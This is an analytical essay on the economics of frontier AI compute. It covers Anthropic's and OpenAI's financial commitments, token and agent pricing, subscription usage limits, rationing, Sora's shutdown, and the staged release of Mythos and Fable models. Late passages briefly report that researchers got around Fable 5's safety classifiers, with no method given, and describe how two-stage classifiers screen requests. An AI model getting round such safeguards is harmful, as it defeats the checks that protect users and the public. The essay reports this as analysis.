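New deals also raised the total. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud, for example, went from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings.

Tully calculates that 70% of the $630 billion, or about $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes it whether or not it uses the capacity. One equipment lease will cost $125.2 billion over five years, or about $25 billion a year, which is more than a third of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

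Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. In June 2026 they had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and most can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. It also had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September. But failing to meet some of its obligations could put it in default on others.

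Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. Anthropic can pay easily if growth resumes, but if growth stalls, prices could fall quickly, because a provider that has already paid for its chips gains from any sale that covers the small extra cost of running them. At the third quarter's sales volume, a 41% fall in average prices would have left Anthropic with just enough revenue to pay for compute and none to pay staff.

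### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

The price of a given level of ability falls fast. In spring 2026, customers could get the ability of OpenAI's best model from nine months earlier by using Kimi K2.6, at less than a seventh of GPT-5.5's price per output token. By December, Amazon was selling Ergo for a quarter less than Kimi K2.6.

A developer can charge a high price only while its model is ahead. The newest models can still cost more than the ones they replace, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at twice the price per token of its Opus models. So customers who always want the best model can see prices rise even as prices fall sharply for others.

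A price per token also says little about what a job will cost, because an agent rereads all its earlier text at every step. If each of n steps adds m tokens, the total amount of rereading is

m × n(n − 1)/2

which roughly quadruples when the number of steps doubles. The table applies this to Ergo, at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Each step adds 1,000 tokens, half of them written by the model. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the provider charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it already holds in its cache.

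| Steps | Tokens reread | Cost at full input price | Cost with cache discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 million | $5.15 | $0.70 |
| 200 | 20 million | $20.30 | $2.39 |

Even with the discount, a job with twice as many steps costs 3.4 times as much. If token prices halve while agents take on jobs with twice as many steps, each job still costs about 70% more.

Customers also care whether the job succeeds. Take the success rates on Amazon's private software tasks, 65.4% for Ergo and 85.3% for Opus 5.5. Suppose an attempt costs $0.70 with Ergo and five times as much, $3.50, with Opus, and that an engineer spends $10 worth of time on every failure before trying again. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost of a completed task is

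(cost of an attempt + failure rate × $10) / success rate

This comes to $6.36 for Ergo and $5.83 for Opus, so Opus is slightly cheaper to use even though it costs five times as much per attempt. If failures cost nothing, Ergo is much cheaper, at $1.07 against $4.10. The prices per attempt are invented, but the example shows why a developer can charge a large premium for a modest lead in reliability. The premium is safest on work where mistakes are expensive, such as professional software development.

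### How the sum shapes what people are offered

Development costs the same however many people use the model, so a provider gains by charging each group of customers close to what it is willing to pay. Suppose 100 people would pay $20 a month and 10 would pay $200. Charging everyone $20 brings in $2,200 a month, and charging everyone $200 brings in $2,000. Selling a basic plan for $20 and a better one for $200 can bring in up to $4,000. The better plan has to offer something the basic one lacks, such as a larger model, faster answers or a higher usage limit. Providers may therefore set some limits on cheap plans to make the expensive plan more attractive, even when they have enough chips for everyone.

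Per-token pricing protects the provider from heavy users because its revenue rises with its costs, while a flat subscription brings in the same revenue however much a customer uses. If output costs $15 per million tokens to serve, half of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5, a $20 subscriber would become unprofitable after about 1.3 million tokens a month. Someone who runs agents all day and uses 3 million tokens a month would cost the provider $25 more than they pay.

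About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based charges, and its existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier. A company with such customers has a strong reason to give them its scarce chips first. But this revenue can fall as quickly as it rose, so Anthropic wants minimum commitments.

Each free user costs little to serve. OpenAI's $4 billion, spread over ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users in late 2025, comes to about $4.40 per user a year, or 37 cents a month. At $15 per million tokens, 37 cents pays for about 25 answers of 1,000 tokens, not counting the cost of processing the questions. A model that costs a tenth as much to run could provide about 250 for the same money. This is the main economic reason to put free users on a small model.

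In January 2026, OpenAI was starting to show advertisements to some ChatGPT users, and Sevilla and colleagues estimated that this could bring in $2–15 billion a year without any new users. The low end is half of what free users cost in 2025, and the high end is nearly four times that cost. At the high end, free users would be profitable, and OpenAI could afford to give them a better model. But it might not, because a better free model gives people less reason to subscribe.

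Companies with other businesses can also recover the cost of training and serving indirectly. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms, which together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, make part of their money through cloud services and advertising. A firm like this can sell access to its model at cost, or give it away, if the model brings customers to its main business.

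### Are today's prices subsidised?

People who say that investors are paying for cheap AI usually cite the companies' losses, while those who disagree cite gross margins. Both can be right, because losses and gross margins count different costs. The table shows how much of each company's revenue, in billions of dollars, is left as more costs are subtracted. The OpenAI figures cover GPT-5's four months and the research from the four months before, while the Anthropic figures cover revenue and research for the first half of 2026.

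| Costs included | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Serving only | +2 | +7.3 to +13.9 |
| Everything except research and development | About 0 | +9.0 |
| Everything | About −5 | −0.7 |

On average, customers paid more for tokens than it cost to serve them, but investors still paid for most of OpenAI's research. Anthropic's customers paid for nearly all of its research, and in the second quarter they covered all of its costs.

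The averages don't show that OpenAI's paying customers and investors subsidise its free users, or that light subscribers subsidise heavy ones. Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, was an extreme case. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that people made about 330 million videos with it in 2025, which cost OpenAI around $250 million and earned very little. They describe this as a heavy subsidy to start a new social network.

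If investors stopped covering losses, OpenAI could in principle stop its research and sell its existing models at about break-even. Rivals would probably overtake those models within months, as Google did with GPT-5. To keep up, OpenAI would have to pay for research out of revenue. Estimates for GPT-5 suggest this would have required prices about 50% higher, even before overheads. But money is still available. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

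## Sharing out capacity when demand exceeds supply

A provider can set its prices carefully and still receive more requests than its chips can process. Until it adds capacity, some customers have to get less than they want, and flat-rate subscriptions make the problem worse.

### Why flat subscriptions strain a provider

Most internet services can charge a flat fee because heavy users cost them little more than light users. Heim told Scientific American that AI is different, because someone who uses it ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much. If ten times as many people each use it ten times as much, the provider needs close to 100 times the compute.

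Suppose a light user on a $20 plan asks a few questions a day, which cost the provider $4 a month to answer, leaving $16. A programmer who uses the model ten times as much costs $40, a loss of $20. The plan still makes money if fewer than 44% of subscribers are like the programmer and the rest are light users. An agent that runs day and night might use ten times as much again, costing $400, and the $380 loss would cancel the profit from about 24 light users.

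If one subscriber in ten runs such an agent and the rest are light users, the average cost is $43.60. The provider could raise the price to $44, but light users would then pay that for $4 worth of computing. If half of them left, the average cost would rise to $76. Capping everyone at $40 worth of use would instead cut the average to $7.60, and the light users wouldn't notice. Heim thinks AI companies currently prefer limits to higher prices for a similar reason, so that everybody gets to use the product.

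These costs are invented, but real gaps can be large. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) cites a programmer who paid $800 a month for several Claude subscriptions and estimated that the same tokens would have cost about $12,000 through the API. API prices include a profit, so Anthropic's cost was lower, though probably still above $800.

### Ways to ration

Higher prices bring in money for more chips and make customers drop the uses they value least. People with the least money lose out, though they may need the model as much as anyone. Subscribers also notice a price rise immediately.

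A usage limit changes how much a subscriber gets for the same price. paddo argues that this makes the limit the real price of a flat plan. Vonk (2026) explains in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* that Anthropic sets two limits on Claude Code. One covers a five-hour window that starts with the user's first message, and the other covers a week. A week has 33 full five-hour windows, so without the weekly limit an agent running nonstop could use 33 allowances, while someone working office hours would use about ten. Heavy users on cheap plans lose the most, and they often hit a limit halfway through a job.

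Peak-hour rules work because a provider has to own enough chips for its busiest hour. Moving work from the afternoon to the night reduces the number of chips needed without reducing the total work. The rules don't hurt people whose tasks can run overnight, but they do hurt people who need answers during working hours, especially if their working day falls within the service's global peak.

A queue copes well with short peaks, but if requests exceed capacity by 10%, the wait grows by six minutes every hour, reaching 36 minutes after six hours. The delay affects everyone equally unless the provider sells places near the front. In August 2026, Anthropic's Max plans, which started at $100 a month, included priority access at busy times, according to ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*.

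Some customers will accept a long wait for a discount. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced batch services in 2024, which charge half the normal token price for results within 24 hours. The provider can run these jobs whenever it has idle chips. Batch services don't work for chatbots or coding agents, because their users are waiting for the answer.

Blocking outside tools removes some of the heaviest use without affecting most subscribers. It also steers customers towards the provider's own products, so it harms the tools' makers as well as their users.

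Closing sign-ups protects service for existing customers but turns away new ones, who may go to a competitor and stay there. GitHub paused new sign-ups for its Copilot coding assistant in April 2026 (LongYield, 2026, *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis*), and Moonshot has also closed sign-ups. A provider can also send more questions to a smaller model or shut down a product, as OpenAI did with Sora.

### Anthropic's limits from March to May 2026

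Anthropic first rewarded people for working outside the busiest hours, 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* doubled the five-hour limits outside those hours from 13 to 28 March. On 26 March, the company also made Free, Pro and Max users' five-hour allowances run out faster during the busiest hours, which make up 30 of the 168 hours in a week. Weekly limits stayed the same.

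Thariq Shihipar, an engineer who works on Claude Code, announced the change on X and attributed it to growing demand. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* reports that he expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan were the most likely to be affected. Only about 2% of those on the $200 plan would notice a difference, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Some heavy users had already posted screenshots of five-hour allowances that ran out in 20 minutes.

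On 4 April, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their allowances in outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that can run agents around the clock. They could still use Claude in these tools by paying per token. The Next Web (2026) reports that some faced costs up to 50 times as high, which would be $1,000 a month for someone who had been paying $20.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company was prioritizing customers of its own products and API. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's creator, whom OpenAI had hired, tried to talk Anthropic out of the block. Saving capacity may not have been the only motive, since the block also hurt a tool with ties to a rival.

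On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would lease all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists this capacity as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The rent, which also covers capacity at Colossus II, is $1.25 billion a month, equal to the monthly fees of 62.5 million Pro subscribers.

The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for most paid plans, ended the peak-hour rule for Claude Code on Pro and Max, and considerably raised API limits for its Opus models. A week later, it temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). It also let subscribers use outside tools again, up to a separate monthly credit.

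### Evidence that capacity had set the limits

Anthropic said that the lease and its other recent deals had allowed it to raise the limits. The change to the API limits supports this explanation, though a company might rather blame a shortage than its profit margin. API customers pay for every token, so a provider with spare chips earns more when they use more. Although it might still cap their use to prevent abuse or sudden surges, a shortage of chips can explain why Anthropic was limiting these customers, which losses on flat subscriptions can't.

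Dario Amodei said at the time that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but seen something more like 80-fold, Gergely reports in *The Pulse*. Amodei didn't say over what period, so we can't calculate Anthropic's chip shortage from these figures.

The new limits took effect immediately, although the chips were due only "within the month". Anthropic may have held some capacity in reserve in case demand kept growing, and released it once it knew more was coming. It could also have moved chips from research to users for a few weeks. Or it may have accepted some strain in return for good publicity. Anthropic announced the lease at its developer conference, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, and developers were the customers complaining most.

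The Colossus 1 deal was also one of several. Anthropic's announcement lists nearly a gigawatt from Amazon by the end of 2026, $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud, and five gigawatts from Google and Broadcom starting in 2027. The Google capacity was too far off to help, but the Amazon and Microsoft deals may have helped.

The lease probably fell far short of doubling Anthropic's capacity, even though the five-hour limits doubled. 220,000 H100s have about the same arithmetic speed as 330,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, though some of the GPUs at Colossus 1 are faster than H100s. About a million Trainium2 chips were already running at sites built for Anthropic. Doubling a limit doesn't double use, because most subscribers never reach it. Weekly limits also didn't change that day, so subscribers who already used their full weekly allowance could only use it up sooner.

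All this is strong evidence that a shortage had set the limits. But the shortage was of chips that Anthropic was willing to devote to its users, and outsiders don't know how many it kept for research. Not every developer was short of chips. Gergely estimates that Colossus 1 held about 45% of SpaceX's AI capacity, and suggests that some of it may have been idle because few people used Grok.

### Business customers

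Large companies face rationing too. Google told Meta around March 2026 that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Reuters' *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026). The shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, and Meta encouraged its staff to use tokens more efficiently. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it.

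A shortage explains Google's limits on Meta's supply better than an attempt to hurt a rival does, although the two companies compete. The newspaper wrote that several other customers were affected to a lesser degree, and Google has also agreed to rent its TPUs to Meta. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had separately said that a lack of computing power was holding back growth at Google Cloud, where the backlog of orders nearly doubled in one quarter.

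In September, The Business Index's *Microsoft's Lost Clients Expose A Global AI Compute Shortage* (2026) reported that Microsoft had turned away paying cloud customers because it lacked capacity, and had lost ground to Amazon. Microsoft now plans to triple its data-centre capacity to more than 38 gigawatts by 2032.

Amazon has little spare capacity either. Andy Jassy said that AWS had largely sold out of large blocks of committed capacity through 2027 and had already allocated part of 2028, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). AWS reserves some capacity for customers who rent without a commitment and for its Bedrock service, but some engineers still report trouble renting ordinary machines. Selling capacity years ahead favours companies that can predict their needs and sign large contracts, so a fast-growing start-up is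 likely to lose out.

Businesses that pay by the token rarely hit subscription limits, but they can exhaust their AI budgets. ServiceNow and Uber had used up their 2026 token budgets by May, according to reporting cited in Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

### Limits in late 2026

The lease didn't end the rationing at Anthropic. When the company brought Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, back into general use around the start of July, it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions within about a week and charge by use, according to *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026). It then extended access several times. By 20 July it had decided to include Fable 5 in the Max and Team Premium plans, at about half the normal usage limits, and give Pro subscribers a one-time $100 credit towards paying for it. *Claude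 is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the phased launch to unexpectedly high demand.

The temporary 50% rise in weekly limits was meant to end on 13 July, but Anthropic moved the date four times. Vonk points out that a company has to honour a permanent rise even on its busiest day, but can choose when a promotion ends. In August, Anthropic said it hoped to make the higher limit permanent but warned that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks.

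Anthropic kept half of the increase. If the standard weekly limit was 100, the promotion had raised it to 150, and from 14 September it fell to 125. Anthropic announced a permanent 25% rise, and added that this was a 17% reduction from the limit then in force. The wording was confusing enough that Reece (2026), who reproduces the post, had to read it several times before realising it was bad news.

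On 30 October, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts on its $200 plan, now called Ultra. Weekly limits on Max and Ultra didn't change, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). The table shows what subscribers had after Fable 5.2 launched on 9 November.

| Plan | Monthly price | Five-hour limit | Fable models |
|---|---|---|---|
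| Pro | $20 | Yes | For one launch week, then through paid credits |
| Max | $100 | Yes | Included |
| Ultra | $200 | None once verified | Included |

For the launch, Anthropic also gave out "resets", which restore the allowance a subscriber has already spent on Fable models. Under Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote*, Max and Ultra subscribers get one reset if they have paid for less than six months and three if they have paid for over a year. A reset costs the provider less than a higher limit because it is a one-off expense.

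OpenAI also loosened its limits at about the same time, doubling the Codex and ChatGPT Work allowances on several expensive plans, according to 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026). Without a five-hour limit, Ultra subscribers can use a whole week's allowance in one busy afternoon, so Anthropic must have been less worried about peak demand than in March. Competition or a wish to sell more $200 plans could also explain the change.

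Loosening usage limits when capacity is short costs money. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that when a data centre is late, a company has to choose between limiting usage, delaying new customers and buying more expensive compute elsewhere. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter, which suggests that it often chose to buy elsewhere.

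### How rationing fails

Usage limits are meant to keep a service running, so if customers face both limits and outages, the provider has probably allowed too much use at the wrong times. Anthropic was in this position in spring 2026. The Information reported that Claude had become less reliable as server capacity did not keep up with demand, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying customers facing both limits and outages.

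Outsiders can get some idea of the cause of a failure from its timing. Failures that cluster in busy weekday hours suggest a shortage of capacity, while failures that follow a software update suggest a bug. Error codes can also help, since Anthropic's API returns 429 when a customer has exceeded their own limit and 529 when the whole service is overloaded.

Unexplained drops in quality are harder to interpret. By late April, some developers were accusing Anthropic of quietly downgrading Opus 4.6, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). Anthropic traced the complaints about Claude Code to a bug and two deliberate changes. Gergely notes that a less thorough Claude Code also uses less compute, so users who knew about the shortage had an obvious reason to be suspicious. Users can switch to another tool when they hit a limit, but they may not notice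 that they are getting worse code until it fails.

Poor communication adds to the distrust. In March, Anthropic promoted the extra off-peak use through its official account but left an engineer to announce the peak-hour rule, after days of complaints. Gergely also describes a Pro subscriber who lost access to Claude Code days after signing up.

Customers can also get around limits by holding several accounts, as the programmer with the $800 bill did. A per-account limit does little to restrain people who can afford more than one account.

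Other users leave, and competitors encourage them. When Anthropic put third-party tools behind a separate credit in May, some users replied that they were switching to Codex, and OpenAI offered new business customers two free months. Public anger is a poor measure of the loss of users, though, because Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter. Cancellations can also understate the loss because, as paddo observes, many professionals pay for three or four AI plans at once and can move their work to another provider when one tightens its limits, without cancelling. A fall in use per subscriber would reveal this shift earlier, but providers rarely publish that figure.

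## Deciding which products to launch, restrict or close

Usage limits divide chips among the customers of one product. A provider short of chips also has to choose between products, and it may close one to free capacity for another.

### Earnings per chip-hour

To compare products, the provider can work out what each one earns for every hour of chip time it uses:

v = (revenue − costs other than chips + value of what the company learns) / chip-hours

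It gives chips to the product with the highest v first, then to the next highest, until it has none left. The products with the lowest v get no chips, even if they would earn more than the chips cost.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, which cost it $2 an hour each, and can't get any more. It splits them evenly between a video app and a coding tool.

| | Video app | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
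| Chip-hours per day | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Revenue per day | $360,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Revenue per chip-hour | $3 | $10 |
| Profit per day after paying for chips | $120,000 | $960,000 |

If enough customers are waiting for the coding tool, the company can earn another $840,000 a day by closing the video app and using its chips to serve them, even though the app makes a profit and has 20 times as many users. If the waiting customers need only 500 chips, the company should move 500 and restrict the app instead of closing it. If it can rent more chips at $2 an hour, it should keep both products.

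A fall in the number of users doesn't lower v by itself, because the product then uses fewer chips too. The fall matters more for a new product that the company runs at a loss in the hope of growth, because the company has little reason to keep paying for it once the growth stops.

The value of what a company learns is the hardest part to estimate, and it can be most of the total. Epoch AI cites reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on compute for inference and $3 billion on compute for training. The training brought in no money until the models were on sale. Executives must guess an experiment's value, so two companies with the same chips and products could reasonably make different choices.

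### How an outsider can test the explanation

Companies don't publish their earnings per chip-hour, but four kinds of public evidence can help.

| Evidence | Points to a shortage of chips | Points to another cause |
|---|---|---|
| The company's statements | It mentioned compute before or when it acted | It mentioned compute only later, or never |
| Later growth in capacity | Access widened soon afterwards | Access stayed restricted |
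| Rivals | Those with more compute kept the same product | Those with more compute dropped it too |
| Demand, law and safety | None of them explains the decision | One of them would have led to the same decision |

A company's explanation for restricting or closing a product is weak evidence of the real reason when it is also the most flattering one. Citing safety sounds better than admitting to a chip shortage, which in turn sounds better than admitting that people stopped using the product.

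GPT-4.5 is a fairly clear case of cost limiting a product's availability. OpenAI released it in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had run out of GPUs, so only subscribers to the $200 plan got the model at first. OpenAI also warned at launch that it might not keep such a compute-intensive model in the API, because it had to balance serving current models against building future ones.

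In April, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model that it said matched or beat GPT-4.5 in many respects, and gave developers until 14 July to stop using GPT-4.5. Paying ChatGPT users kept access to the older model, so a safety or legal problem is unlikely to have been the reason. Even at $150 per million tokens, GPT-4.5 apparently brought in too little revenue from developers to justify the chip time it used.

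### Sora

OpenAI launched its Sora video app on 30 September 2025. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. It closed the app and website on 26 April and scheduled the API to close on 24 September (OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*).

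OpenAI cited compute from the start, telling CNN (2026) that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. Altman later said the company needed to "concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies (quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*).

OpenAI moved Sora's computing resources to a new model, code-named Spud, before it announced Sora's closure, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Spud was meant for coding and business products. In *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*, Tangermann reads the Journal's report as showing that OpenAI closed Sora because it wanted the chips for this work, not because of Sora's bills or copyright problems.

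Rivals' decisions fit this explanation too. Google and xAI, the developer of Grok, both kept their video models. Google has far more compute than OpenAI, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had enough to rent some out. Much smaller companies such as Runway and Luma also sell AI video, but they don't have a popular coding tool that could use the same chips, so video may well be the best use of their chip-hours.

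Other causes may have contributed. By March, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on one public leaderboard of video models, behind models from Google, xAI, ByteDance and Kling. The Decoder reports copyright trouble and worries inside OpenAI that low-quality videos would damage its brand. Copyright alone doesn't explain the closure well, because OpenAI had recently agreed to license more than 200 Disney characters. Disney had also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and the closure ended that deal before any money changed hands.

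OpenAI also wanted to do fewer things. On the day it announced Sora's closure, it scaled back its plans to handle purchases for shoppers, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). A chip shortage can't easily explain that change, because handling purchases takes little computing power. The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026) quotes a defence of the narrower strategy, that a company can't "compete on 30 different fronts".

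### Where the estimates of Sora's cost came from

Press reports put Sora's running cost at anything from $1 million to $15 million a day. The high figure comes from Forbes (2025), which published it in November 2025, near the height of the app's popularity. An analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald had estimated that a ten-second video took 40 minutes of GPU time. At just under $2 an hour, that is about $1.30. Forbes assumed that a quarter of the app's 4.5 million users each posted ten videos a day:

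4.5 million × 0.25 × 10 × $1.30 ≈ $14.6 million a day

Forbes presented this as a rough estimate, and OpenAI declined to comment. The number of videos per person is the weakest part of the estimate. The free allowance was later only about five a day, so an average of ten could not have lasted.

The figures also imply a surprisingly large number of chips. At 40 minutes of GPU time each, 11.25 million videos a day would take 7.5 million GPU-hours, or about 312,000 GPUs running nonstop. If these were H100s, they would have made up 18% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025.

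The low figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which cited one unnamed person for the claim, quoted by Kotaku, that Sora "was losing roughly a million dollars a day". A loss is cost minus revenue, so the running cost was somewhat higher. How much higher depends on how OpenAI divided subscription revenue between Sora and ChatGPT, since most of Sora's revenue came from ChatGPT subscribers.

Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of $250 million for 2025 falls between the two. It averages $2.7 million a day over the 93 days from launch to the end of the year. They assumed about a third as many videos as Forbes did and a little over half the cost per video.

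| Origin | Dollars per day | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Forbes | 15 million | Running cost in autumn 2025, based on assumed use |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2.7 million | Average running cost from launch to the end of 2025 |
| The Wall Street Journal | 1 million | Loss, according to one unnamed person |

Falling use could explain much of the remaining gap. The Journal reported that Sora peaked at about a million daily users and then fell below 500,000. At Forbes' cost per video, $1 million pays for about 770,000 videos, or about 1.5 for each of 500,000 users, which seems a plausible average.

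Later articles dropped the caveats. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) states the $15 million as fact. An article from Fudan University attributes to Forbes an estimate that Sora had cost more than $5 billion since its launch. Forbes had multiplied its daily figure by 365 to show what a year would cost, and the app was open for less than seven months.

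The choice of estimate affects how we explain the closure. At $2 an hour, $1 million a day pays for about 21,000 GPUs, or just over 1% of OpenAI's computing power, and freeing that many would not have done much to relieve a shortage. But OpenAI also avoided the cost of training Sora's successor. The Sora team had proposed a model that would make videos inside ChatGPT, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the high cost of training it led the company to give up video generation altogether.

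The best explanation for Sora's closure is that OpenAI had a better use for the chips, including those the next video model would have needed. Sora would probably have survived if it had kept growing, because OpenAI had hoped to build a social network around it. The Sora team now works on simulating the physical world for robotics, so OpenAI has kept the underlying technology and still uses chips to learn from video models.

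### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix them before attackers had similar tools. The organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, with up to $100 million in free credits.

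Many people suspected that a shortage of chips was behind the limited release. The Financial Times reported that sources had pointed to capacity as a reason. According to The Edge Singapore, OpenAI suggested the same in a note to investors, citing the analyst Ben Thompson. OpenAI had an interest in this explanation, since the note also presented its own larger computing capacity as an advantage. Anthropic replied that it had restricted the model purely for safety, according to Lee (2026) in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*.

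The shortage was real. In an interview published in June, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said the 80-fold growth he had described was an annual rate. Revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, and Anthropic hadn't planned for that. Mythos Preview was also expensive. If its price roughly reflected its serving cost, each token took five times as much chip time as an Opus token, so a general release would have taken many chips away from existing customers.

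Amodei has said that Mythos used only a tiny fraction of Anthropic's compute. That is easy to believe, since even the full $100 million in credits is less than 1% of what Anthropic's customers paid in the second quarter. But few people were allowed to use the model, so we can't use his figure to estimate how much compute the public would have used.

He also said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. If Anthropic had no chips to spare, it would have lost less by holding the model back, because it would already have been using those chips to serve other paying customers. So his remark counts slightly against the capacity explanation, though he has good reason to present the decision as a sacrifice.

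The choice of customers is better evidence. A company that is short of chips can charge a high price and sell to whoever will pay it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Anthropic instead chose organisations that maintain important software and gave many of them free use, which safety concerns explain better than a shortage of chips does.

### How the public got Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the existing partners. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking or certain kinds of biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less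 than Mythos Preview.

In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as saying that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". This matches Anthropic's statement in April that a wider release would depend on better safeguards.

But the Colossus 1 lease in May had also given Anthropic more chips at about the same time as its safeguards improved. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. It may have hurried to finish them because it finally had the chips to serve the public, or this may have been the usual rush before a launch.

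Comparing the two versions is a better test than looking at the date. They have the same price and, apart from the classifiers, should cost about the same to run. Once Fable 5 was open to everyone, opening Mythos 5 as well would mostly have moved people from one version to the other and barely changed the number of chips needed, so a shortage of chips can't explain why Anthropic kept Mythos restricted. The difference in access remained in November, when Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 and $40 but Anthropic still offered Mythos 5.2 only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

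Capacity limited subscribers' access to Fable 5. Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day, but Anthropic planned to include the model in flat-rate plans only until 22 June, and to bring it back "when sufficient capacity allows". Both groups used the same model with the same safeguards, so cost had to be the reason for treating them differently.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models for a third reason, US export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The US government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but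 it still trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Someone who knew only about Anthropic's chip shortage could easily have blamed it for the models' absence during those 18 days.

Competition then changed Anthropic's plans for subscribers. Willison (2026) argues in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made it untenable to charge all subscribers separately for Fable 5, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. Under the rule, serving Fable 5 to subscribers became more valuable because it kept them from leaving. Willison wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up the chips.

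Anthropic probably limited who could use Mythos for safety reasons, and it chose how to sell Fable to subscribers based on the capacity it had. Its reasons for restricting Mythos Preview in April are harder to separate, because safety was enough to justify the decision and the chip shortage meant Anthropic gave up less by making it. But Anthropic kept its least restricted version from the public after it had found more chips, so it would probably have restricted Mythos Preview then even with chips to spare.

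### What safeguards add to the serving cost

A classifier needs its own chip time because it, too, has to read the conversation. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, described in early 2025, increased the compute needed for serving by 23.7%. With that overhead, a company short of chips can serve only about 81 users with chips that could otherwise serve 100.

Anthropic published a much cheaper design in January 2026, which adds about 1%. A small classifier first checks every conversation, partly by using numbers the main model has already computed. Only suspicious conversations go to a larger classifier. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers relative to the cost of the answer, and f is the share of conversations that reach the second, the overhead is

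c₁ + f × c₂

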